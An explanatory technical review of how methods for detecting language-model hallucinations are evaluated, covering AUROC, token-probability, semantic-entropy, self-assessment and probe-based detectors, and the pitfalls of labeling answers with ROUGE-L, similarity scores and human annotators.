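# Evaluating detection of unknown facts in overconfident language models

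## What these evaluations test

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It will usually answer a factual question fluently, whether or not it learned the fact in training. Researchers call a false or unsupported answer a hallucination, and they have proposed many methods, called detectors, for catching hallucinations. A detector gives each answer a score, and a higher score should mean that the answer is more likely to be false or that the model is more likely not to know the fact. To evaluate a detector, researchers ask a model questions, decide which of its answers are false, and check whether those answers got the higher scores.

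The "or" in that definition hides a problem, which two prompts from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrate. Given the words "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Portland". Johnston is obscure, so the model has learned almost nothing about her and produces a plausible city. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Chicago". This is also false (he was born in Honolulu), but the model has learned a great deal about Obama, and his name appears with Chicago so often in its training text that the model readily produces it. The first error comes from ignorance of the person, but the second comes from a strong association, and a detector that looks for ignorance may well miss errors of this second kind.

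### Three questions a test can ask

Testing whether an answer is false means comparing it with the facts, regardless of what the model knows. A model that gives "Portland" as the birthplace of every obscure American will occasionally be right, even though it knows none of their birthplaces.

*Does the model lack the fact?* *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) treats knowledge as a spectrum, from little or no association between a question and its right answer to a strong association that usually produces the right answer. A model can give false answers anywhere on this spectrum. Researchers can't directly observe where a model falls for a given fact, so they use procedures such as asking the same question many times and counting the correct replies. A model that lacks the fact should consult an outside source or decline to answer,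 whereas a different prompt may be enough to get the right answer from a model that has it.

Some of these evaluations test whether a model signals doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. "I don't know" would have been a better reply, but ordinary marking gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A blind guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, and a model never scores lower by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

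Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, also criticize accuracy scores because a model that invents answers scores the same as one that declines the same questions. They instead sort responses into four groups: abstentions, hedged answers, confident correct answers and confident wrong answers. They count any answer worded without qualification as confident, regardless of the figure the model gives when asked in a separate turn how sure it is.

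The three questions come apart in most combinations:

| What the model writes | Is it false? | Is the fact unknown? | Does it signal doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Portland", for Johnston | yes | yes | no |
| "Portland", for another obscure person who happens to come from there | no | yes | no |
| "Chicago", for Obama, from a model that usually gives "Honolulu" | yes | no | no |
| "Possibly Portland, but I am not sure", for Johnston | yes | yes | yes |
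| "I don't know", for Johnston | nothing to mark | yes | yes |

The first row is a fabricated answer in the strict sense, because the model does not know the fact and presents a specific falsehood as true. Many protocols have no separate label for that row. For example, *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) counts a response as factual if it contains the reference answer (the short answer the dataset lists as correct) and as a hallucination otherwise. Under that rule, every row of the table except the lucky guess is labeled a hallucination, including the honest refusal.

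### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next one. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be very likely, and after "Charles", "Darwin" should be. The model can produce an answer even when it doesn't have the fact, because some token always has the highest probability, whether the question is about Darwin or Brenda Johnston.

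There are two basic ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time, the greedy answer. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. With temperature $T$, a token of probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

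At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change, and as $T$ approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains. At $T = 0.5$ the four probabilities above become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02. The most likely token becomes more likely, while the probabilities of the unlikely tokens fall close to zero but never reach it.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step, so it can miss the most probable complete answer, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This matters when a detector relies on probabilities. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while another has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the second answer is more probable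 (0.36 against 0.30), but greedy decoding produces the first.

The greedy answer also doesn't show how much more likely it was than the alternatives. The model prints "Portland" whether that city has a probability of 0.9 or has 0.08 while a dozen other cities have 0.07 each. Several samples would show the difference, because in the second case they would scatter over many cities. Many detectors use that scatter, or the probabilities behind it.

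*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes overconfidence as models systematically overestimating their chance of being correct. More exactly, a model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct. A model that attaches 90% confidence to each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The term applies to a set of answers. A single false answer with high probability is a confident error, and a model can make some of these without being overconfident overall. The source of the confidence figure also matters, because the probability of the tokens and the percentage a model states when asked are different measurements.

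### From question to summary number

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the standard test. A function labels each generated answer correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer, and the test measures how well the detector's scores track the incorrect answers. In practice this takes five steps, and the protocol of Cheang and colleagues is a convenient example.

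Most of these evaluations use closed-book question answering, a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). The model gets the question alone, without a passage to read or a collection to search, so any correct answer comes from what it stored in training or from luck. Cheang and colleagues build their questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with templates such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They ask about parents, spouses and birth dates. They use birthplace prompts only as illustrations, because a city, a state or a country could each be a correct answer. Question sets can differ in how obscure their subjects are and whether each question has exactly one right answer.

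Cheang and colleagues record the greedy answer each model generates. The model, prompt wording, decoding rule and permitted answer length can all vary.

The **label** records whether the answer counts as correct. In this protocol, a program first extracts the name or date from the answer and compares it with the reference. If they do not match, a judge model (a second language model prompted with marking instructions) decides. The judge is prompted to ignore hedges such as "it is possible that", so a hedged false answer gets the same mark as an unhedged one, and the protocol deliberately leaves out the third question. The judge can also report that the reference answer itself is wrong. This is a sensible precaution, since the paper's own introduction counts "Chicago" as the right city for where Obama studied, although he took his degrees in New York and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught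 in Chicago. The source of the label, its strictness and its treatment of refusals can all vary.

Each detector gives each answer a single score. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, a higher score means a higher risk of hallucination. Some papers instead score the chance that the answer is factual, so a higher score means a lower risk. The score might come from the probability of the answer's tokens, or from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Detectors vary in how much access to the model they need, how many extra samples they draw, and whether they are trained on labelled answers.

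A single number then measures how well the scores agree with the labels. Evaluations can differ in which metric they use and which answers they group into one comparison.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) observes that no dataset contains a model's true uncertainty about each answer. Evaluations therefore use correctness instead, and the labels only estimate correctness. A detector may be described as finding unknown facts, but the standard protocol tests only how well it predicts whether answers are correct.

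### AUROC

The usual summary number is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from radar engineering and explains little. The definition is simple: AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen correct one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{correct}}).$$

A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

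Take four answers. Two are false, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two are correct, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each false answer with each correct one gives four comparisons:

| False answer | Correct answer | Is the false answer higher? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |

Three pairs out of four are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

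AUROC can also be computed from the curve it is named after, with the same result. Someone who uses a detector has to choose a cut-off and flag every answer that scores above it. A cut-off of 0.5 flags the answers at 0.9 and 0.6, which catches half of the false answers and wrongly flags half of the correct ones. Lowering the cut-off from 1 to 0 and plotting the share of false answers caught against the share of correct answers wrongly flagged produces a staircase-shaped curve with an area of 0.75 under it. AUROC therefore summarizes performance across all cut-offs but doesn't show which one to use.

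AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the top answer had scored 0.61 instead of 0.9. This means a detector can get a perfect AUROC even when the model is very overconfident. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to every correct answer and 95% to every false one, and half of its answers are false. A detector that ranks answers by low confidence would still score 1.0. Overconfidence lowers AUROC only when it changes the order, as when "Chicago" gets a higher probability than many correct answers.

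The formula also leaves out the share of answers that are false, which matters a great deal to a user. For example, a cut-off might catch 80% of false answers and wrongly flag 10% of correct ones. If half of all answers are false, 89% of the flagged answers will be false, but if only 5% of all answers are false, that figure drops to 30%.

A detector's score also depends on which answers are paired. Most evaluations pool all questions, so an answer about Johnston is compared with an answer about Obama. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) notes that pooling can reward a detector for spotting the questions on which models tend to fail. For example, a detector that gave every answer about Johnston 0.8 and every answer about Obama 0.1 might score very well when all questions are pooled. It would score exactly 0.5 on several answers to the same question,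 because all its comparisons would be ties.

Changing the labels can change the result just as much, even when every score stays fixed. Suppose that, of the four answers above, the false one at 0.9 is "Portland" for Johnston, and the false one at 0.4 is "Chicago" from a model that usually answers "Honolulu". Suppose also that the correct answer at 0.6 was a lucky guess about a person the model didn't know, and that the model did know the one at 0.2. If the answers are labeled by whether the model knows the fact, the unknown facts have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the known facts have scores of 0.4 and 0.2. All four pairs are then in the right order, so the AUROC is 1.0, although the same scores are mediocre at detecting false answers.

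## The detectors that are compared

A detector can score a question before the model answers it, or it can score a particular answer. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, write a question-level score as $U(x)$ and an answer-level score as $U(x, y)$, where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. If a model that usually gives "Honolulu" as Obama's birthplace happens to print "Chicago", an answer-level score can separate the slip from the usual answer, but a question-level score can't, because it is the same for both cities. However, a question-level score is the more natural test for unknown facts, because it should be high for Johnston's birthplace even when the model guesses correctly.

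Several popular detectors fall between the two. They sample multiple answers and measure how much these vary, which gives one score for the whole set. An evaluation then assigns that score to a single answer, often the greedy one.

### Scoring the question alone

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1 and marked them. A question with 20 correct answers appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so its predicted P(IK) should be about 0.67. They then added an extra output to the model, fine-tuned the whole model on these labels, and read P(IK) from that output at the last token of the question.

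The method assumes that the model's internal state at the end of a question already shows whether a correct answer will follow. Kadavath and colleagues point out that the model might instead learn how hard a question is in general. That detector would miss a gap in an easy subject, such as a famous person who rarely appears in this model's training text.

Chen, de Melo and colleagues use detectors that need no training. Their prompt tells the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the question accurately. A program then computes how probable "Yes" is relative to "No" at the last token of the prompt, without generating a reply. This score is called P(Yes). Their main method, Internal Confidence, extends the calculation to the model's inner layers. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every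 token. Internal Confidence computes P(Yes) from the activations at many layers and token positions, then takes a weighted average in which the last layer and last token count most. It would miss a question the model can't answer if that question resembles ones the model can, as asking for Johnston's birthplace resembles asking for Obama's.

### Token probabilities

The simplest answer-level detectors use the probabilities of the tokens the model printed. Their product falls with every extra token, so a long answer looks riskier than a short one even if the model was equally sure of every word. The usual correction is to average the logarithms over the $N$ tokens of the answer,

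$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ the tokens before it. Perplexity is $e^{-\ell}$, and a higher perplexity means a higher risk.

Correcting for length can change how answers are ranked. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, and two tokens at 0.6 each have a product of 0.36, so the two answers are about equally risky by this measure. Their perplexities are 1.11 and 1.67, so the short answer looks much riskier by perplexity. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) interpret the correction as an assumption that a model's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on the length of its answer. They find little theoretical support for it, and note that it may be wrong when the reference answers are short, because an answer's length is then evidence of whether it is correct.

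Averaging also dilutes the effect of the token that contains the answer. If a model answers with the single token "Portland" at a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. If it puts the same word in a ten-token sentence and gives the other nine tokens 0.99 each, the perplexity is 1.19. The SAR method addresses this by giving more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning.

Papers also use the name "perplexity" for different quantities. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for $-\ell$, without the exponential. Both versions rank answers identically, so they have the same AUROC, but their values can't be compared.

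All of these scores assume that a model gives its false answers lower probabilities than its correct ones, so they would miss a confident error such as "Chicago" for Obama. They can also flag correct answers when a model is sure of the fact but unsure of the wording, because the probability is then divided among several phrasings.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) presents a current variant called TopK. It measures how evenly the probability spreads over the most likely candidate tokens at each position, then combines the average of these measurements with how much the model's confidence varies across several sampled answers. TopK uses more information than perplexity, but it still rates a false answer as safe if the model gives it high probability every time.

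### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to deal with the wording problem. It takes three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely probability is spread.

With $p(c \mid x)$ as the probability of meaning group $c$ for question $x$, the formula is

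$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Take ten answers about Johnston's birthplace, of which seven say Portland, two say Seattle and one says Denver. Using the share of samples in each group as its probability gives

$$-(0.7\log 0.7 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is $-1 \times \log 1 = 0$. Ten different answers give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

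Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping answers by meaning with a question about the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over the exact strings is still 0.94, but semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

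To get the group probabilities, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, add up the length-corrected probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. They also define a "discrete" version that ignores token probabilities and counts samples, as in the Johnston example. Kuhn and colleagues use a different estimator, which averages $-\log p$ over the groups with equal weight. This can reverse which of two questions ranks as more uncertain. Their estimator gives 1.42 for group shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 1.11 for shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while the formula above gives 0.80 and 1.09.

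The rule for grouping varies as well. Kuhn and colleagues group two answers if each entails the other in the context of the question, as judged by a small model trained to recognize entailment. When they checked this model against 300 hand-labelled cases, it was right in 92.7% of those from one dataset and 95.5% of those from another. Farquhar and colleagues prompt GPT-3.5 to make the same decision. Pawar and colleagues convert each answer to a vector and group answers whose vectors are similar enough, with a threshold they choose for each dataset. A rule that separates answers too finely overstates the model's uncertainty. In one case from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

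Semantic entropy assumes that a model that doesn't know a fact will give different answers when asked again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Ten identical answers score 0, whether they are all "Chicago" or all "Honolulu".

An unknown fact can also go undetected. If a model has never learned where Johnston was born but gives "Portland" a probability of 0.9, ten samples will all be "Portland" about 35% of the time.

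The score is also the same for every answer to a question. In the Johnston example, "Denver" and "Portland" both get 0.80, although one sample supports Denver and seven support Portland. Pawar and colleagues test CoCoA, a method that scores each answer separately. It multiplies an answer's uncertainty by its average difference in meaning from the other samples, so "Denver" would usually score higher than "Portland".

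### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then repeats the question, gives the model's answer as a proposed answer, and offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Some papers use the probability of "False" instead.

In a second version, the prompt lists five sampled answers before asking whether one of them is right. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, the sampled answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the answer to be judged is "James Monroe". The list shows that Jefferson came up twice, so this version mixes self-assessment with the agreement between samples that semantic entropy measures.

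For "P(True)", Farquhar and colleagues go further and put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, each with the correct verdict. They call this version supervised because it needs labelled answers. Two results reported as "P(True)" may therefore come from methods with quite different inputs.

The idea behind P(True) is that recognizing a right answer should be easier than producing one. This seems plausible when sampling happened to produce a poor token, but less so when a strong association produced the error, because the association that makes "Chicago" a likely answer may also make "True" a likely verdict. Kadavath and colleagues observe that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible.

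A model's output can also include a statement of confidence, either as a phrase ("almost certain") or a percentage. *OpenHalDet* calls this verbalized confidence and computes it from the text of a single output. Unlike P(True), the score comes from what the model writes rather than from token probabilities. Researchers have to choose how to convert phrases to numbers before they can rank them.

According to *OpenHalDet*, the method depends on whether stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. AUROC has a weaker requirement, since it depends only on how the answers are ranked. Ties are probably the bigger problem in practice. If a model writes "95%" after nearly every answer, nearly every pair of a correct and a false answer is tied, and the AUROC stays close to 0.5. The method will miss any false answer that the model states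 as confidently as its correct ones.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried a question-level version, training the model to write its confidence that it could answer, in steps of ten percentage points. Early experiments showed no major gain over the extra output they used for P(IK), and they dropped this version.

### Probes on activations

The most widely used probe is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how it works. Azaria and Mitchell fed true and false statements into two 32-layer models and recorded the activations at five layers, from the 16th to the last. For each layer, they trained a small neural network to output the chance that a statement was true. They trained on five of the six topics the statements covered and tested on the sixth, so that the network couldn't succeed by learning the facts of one topic.

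The original test used prepared statements rather than a model's own answers to questions. *LUMOS* (2026) later adapted the method to multiple-choice questions. It joins the question to each of the four options in turn, takes the activations at the last token, and chooses the option with the highest truth score.

How the layer is chosen affects how far the result can be trusted. *LUMOS* selects the layer on separate development data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests six layers and reports the best one for each combination of model and probe, which may slightly overstate the probe's performance because the best of six results is partly due to luck.

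A probe relies on truth leaving a pattern in the activations, and on that pattern being the same in new data as in the training data. The second condition is less likely to hold. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and cites the conclusion that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in such statements. A probe is likely to miss kinds of errors that were absent from its training data, as well as falsehoods that the model has stored in the same way as facts.

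A probe can also be trained on labels as a question-level detector. Farquhar and colleagues use a variant of P(IK) that needs less compute, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's final activations whether the model answered correctly. Its architecture is close to SAPLMA's, but SAPLMA predicts whether a statement is true.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, try to make probes less dependent on the subject. They take the activations $h_Q$ at the end of the question and $h_A$ at the end of the answer, and remove from the second whatever points in the direction of the first:

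$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\,h_Q.$$

If each vector had only two numbers, with $h_Q = (1, 0)$ and $h_A = (3, 2)$, removing the part of $h_A$ that lies along $h_Q$ would leave $v_\perp = (0, 2)$. This part is removed on the assumption that most of what changes between subjects, such as trivia and medicine, lies along the question's direction. One probe is trained on $v_\perp$ alone, for use on new subjects, and another on $v_\perp$ together with $h_Q$, for use on familiar ones. The second probe can learn from $h_Q$ which questions the model tends to fail. That probably helps on familiar data, but it makes it harder to say what the probe has detected.

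### Spread in activations

EigenScore, the method in *INSIDE*, measures disagreement between samples from the model's activations, without comparing the texts. Chen, Liu and colleagues draw ten answers and represent each by the activations of its last token in the model's middle layer. They then build a ten-by-ten matrix $\Sigma$ that records how these vectors relate to one another, add a small constant $\alpha = 0.001$ along its diagonal, and compute

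$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of answers, $I_K$ is the identity matrix, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the adjusted matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how far the vectors extend in one independent direction. Ten identical vectors extend in only one, so the other nine eigenvalues equal 0.001, and their logarithms of about −6.9 pull the score down. Answers with different meanings should spread in more directions and raise it.

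The method makes nearly the same assumption as semantic entropy, but also assumes that answers close in meaning have close activations. It would miss the same repeated errors, a problem that Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To address it, they clip extreme activations in the second-to-last layer, because they think these push the model toward overconfident, repetitive answers. They also sample at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues use 1. The lower temperature makes the samples agree more often before any detector is applied.

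*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the determinant with the effective rank, which is easier to interpret. The method collects activations from several answers, and optionally several layers, as the columns of a matrix. It then rescales the matrix's singular values, which measure its extent in each direction, so that they sum to 1. The effective rank is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled values. It is 1 if all the columns point the same way and 10 if ten columns of equal length are at right angles to each other. Semantic entropy can be interpreted in the same way. The split of seven, two and one has an entropy of 0.80, and $e^{0.80}$ is about 2.2, so the split is as varied as 2.2 equally common answers.

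LLM-Check applies a calculation similar to EigenScore's to the tokens within a single answer, according to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025). It therefore assumes that the model's internal states are spread differently in a false answer than in a correct one, and would miss a false answer that the model processes the same way as a true one.

### A second model as the detector

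Another option is to give the question and the answer to a different model, in the simplest version using the P(True) prompt. Unlike a judge model that supplies labels, this model must not receive the reference answer. If one model does both jobs, its mistakes will appear in both the scores and the labels, and the detector will look better than it is.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the second model's activations instead of its verdict. They feed it the question and the first model's answer, train a probe on the activations this produces, and combine the result with an ordinary probe on the first model:

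$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is chosen on validation data. The method assumes that two models seldom give the same false answer, so the second can expose the first's confident errors. It would miss misconceptions that both models learned from similar training text, and errors about people as obscure as Johnston, whom neither model may have learned about.

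This approach tests the answer more than the knowledge of the model that wrote it. When Tan and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to check a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$. At that weight, the score used no activations from the smaller model, so it did not detect that model's own uncertainty.

### What each detector needs

*OpenHalDet* sorts detectors into black-box methods, which use only text, gray-box methods, which also use probabilities, and white-box methods, which need activations. The full requirements are more varied:

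| Detector | Repeated samples | Token probabilities | Open weights | Labelled data | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | for training | no | yes | yes | no |
| Internal Confidence | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Perplexity | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Semantic entropy | yes | not if it counts samples | no | no | for grouping |
| P(True) | in some versions | yes | no | in some versions | no |
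| Stated confidence | no | no | no | no | no |
| SAPLMA and similar probes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| EigenScore, effective rank | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| LLM-Check | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Second model, prompted | no | unless it states a figure | no | no | yes |
| Second model, with probes | no | no | yes, for both | yes | yes |

Anyone outside the company that runs a closed model can use only the detectors in the rows that don't require open weights. Pawar and colleagues write that these models return text and sometimes token log-probabilities, but not activations. GPT-4 did not return log-probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they used the counting version of semantic entropy. GPT-4 began returning them later.

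Even where probabilities are available, they may be incomplete. Pawar and colleagues requested the five most likely candidates for each token, but GPT-5.4 returned only one. That is enough for perplexity, but TopK can no longer be used to compare candidates. P(True) also becomes harder to calculate, because if the model replies "(B)" with a probability of 0.7, we know only that "(A)" had a probability of at most 0.3. The other closed models in the study were GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1, so it doesn't show what Anthropic or Google return. Stated confidence and the counting version of semantic entropy need only text and should work with any closed model. A probe on an open second model should too, if the researcher drops the half of the score that depends on the closed model's activations.

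## Marking answers as correct, false or fabricated

An AUROC compares a detector's scores with a set of labels, so errors in the labels make the result inaccurate. Most evaluations label answers automatically by comparing each one with the dataset's short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that this comparison can apply either of two criteria, and that researchers who want one may get the other without noticing.

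### Two criteria for a hallucinated answer

Suppose an answer makes one or more claims. For each claim $c$, let $s(c)$ be 1 if the dataset's reference answers support it and 0 if they don't. Likewise, let $k(c)$ be 1 if they contradict it, and $u(c)$ be 1 if it is both specific and untrue. Under the criterion of reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated (labeled 1) if it makes any claim that the references don't support:

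$$y_{\text{faith}} = \max_{c}\,\bigl(1 - s(c)\bigr).$$

Under the criterion of factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it makes a claim that contradicts the references, or one that is both specific and untrue:

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \max_{c}\,\max\bigl(k(c),\, u(c)\bigr).$$

Under both formulas, one bad claim makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. A claim is specific if it gives a name, date, number or similar checkable detail.

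One question in the study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered Melbourne and added that the city "is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". This is true, but the word "Melbourne" alone doesn't support it, so the answer is hallucinated under the faithfulness criterion and correct under the factual one. Some simpler answers to the same question show where the criteria agree:

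| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | correct | correct |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" | hallucinated | correct |
| "Melbourne, founded in 1935" (it was 1835) | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| "Sydney" | hallucinated | hallucinated |

Faithfulness is a sensible criterion for some tasks, such as summarization, where adding a fact that isn't in the document is a fault even if it is true. In closed-book question answering, however, the reference is usually an answer of a word or two, and it was never meant to contain everything true about the subject.

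Neither formula has a term for the model's knowledge, so this kind of label can show that an answer is false but not that it is fabricated.

### Human marking

Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels to test automatic labels against. They drew 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, giving 900 answers. An annotator checked each answer for factual correctness against the reference answer, and consulted Wikipedia or the web when the reference wasn't enough to judge a claim. By this standard, 401 answers were hallucinated and 499 were not.

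A second annotator independently marked 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3%. Two people who marked at random would also agree fairly often, so the study reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which was about 50%. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two annotators' kappa was 0.808, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.729 to 0.879. They agreed least on TruthfulQA, where kappa was 0.690. One person assigned the other 600 labels, so a small part of the measured error in any automatic method below may come from that annotator's mistakes.

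### Word overlap and similarity

ROUGE-L is the most common overlap measure. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then takes the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the answer's words in that series and the share of the reference's words. If the reference is one word and an answer of $n$ words contains it, the shares are $1/n$ and 1, and the score is

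$$\frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{n} + 1} = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

The Yarra answer has 19 words in full, so it scores 0.10.

Researchers then choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct. Valjakka and colleagues list the rules used in five papers from 2024. Two are the papers that introduced EigenScore and the *Nature* version of semantic entropy. The others are *Shifting Attention to Relevance* by Duan and colleagues (the source of the SAR method), *Semantic Density* by Qiu and Miikkulainen, and a paper by Yin, Srinivasa and Chang on the local intrinsic dimension of activations.

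| Paper | An answer counts as correct if |
|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L or sentence similarity is above 0.5 |
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L is above 0.3 |
| Chen and colleagues (EigenScore) | ROUGE-L is above 0.5, or, as a separate measure, cosine similarity is above 0.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | ROUGE-L is at least 0.5; also tested with at least 0.3 and with an entailment model |
| Farquhar and colleagues, sentence-length answers | GPT-4 decides that it means the same as the expected answer |

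These differences matter even for very short answers. "It is Melbourne" has three words and scores exactly 0.5, so it is correct under Yin and colleagues' rule but false under Chen and colleagues' rule. "The city is called Melbourne" has five words and scores 0.33, so it passes only at a cut-off of 0.3, and would fail there too if it were one word longer.

Longer references cause the opposite problem. If the reference were "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne", then "The River Yarra flows through Sydney" would share five of its six words and score 0.83. It would count as correct under every ROUGE-L rule in the table.

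For each answering model, Valjakka and colleagues chose the ROUGE-L cut-off that agreed best with the human labels. These cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the published ones. Even with these cut-offs, kappa was only 0.403 to 0.483, and ROUGE-L missed 197 of the 401 hallucinated answers. When the researchers chose the cut-off on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the rest, kappa fell slightly, to between 0.353 and 0.473.

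Other measures replace the words with vectors that represent their meaning. Cosine similarity compares one vector for the answer with one for the reference, while BERTScore matches the vectors of individual tokens. This should help with paraphrases, but "Melbourne" and "Sydney" are likely to have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. With the best cut-offs, BERTScore did about as well as ROUGE-L overall, with a kappa of 0.387 to 0.486, but it made a different mix of errors, flagging 128 correct answers and missing 127 hallucinated ones.

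The models in this study answered as general assistants and could write up to 96 or 128 tokens, so many of their answers ran to several sentences. Overlap rules probably work better when the prompt asks for a word or a short phrase, and the published cut-offs make more sense there. Researchers therefore can't safely apply one paper's cut-off to a model that writes longer answers.

### Entailment models

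Valjakka and colleagues used an entailment model with 11 billion parameters to estimate the probability that each answer followed from the reference. They labeled an answer hallucinated if this probability was below 0.5.

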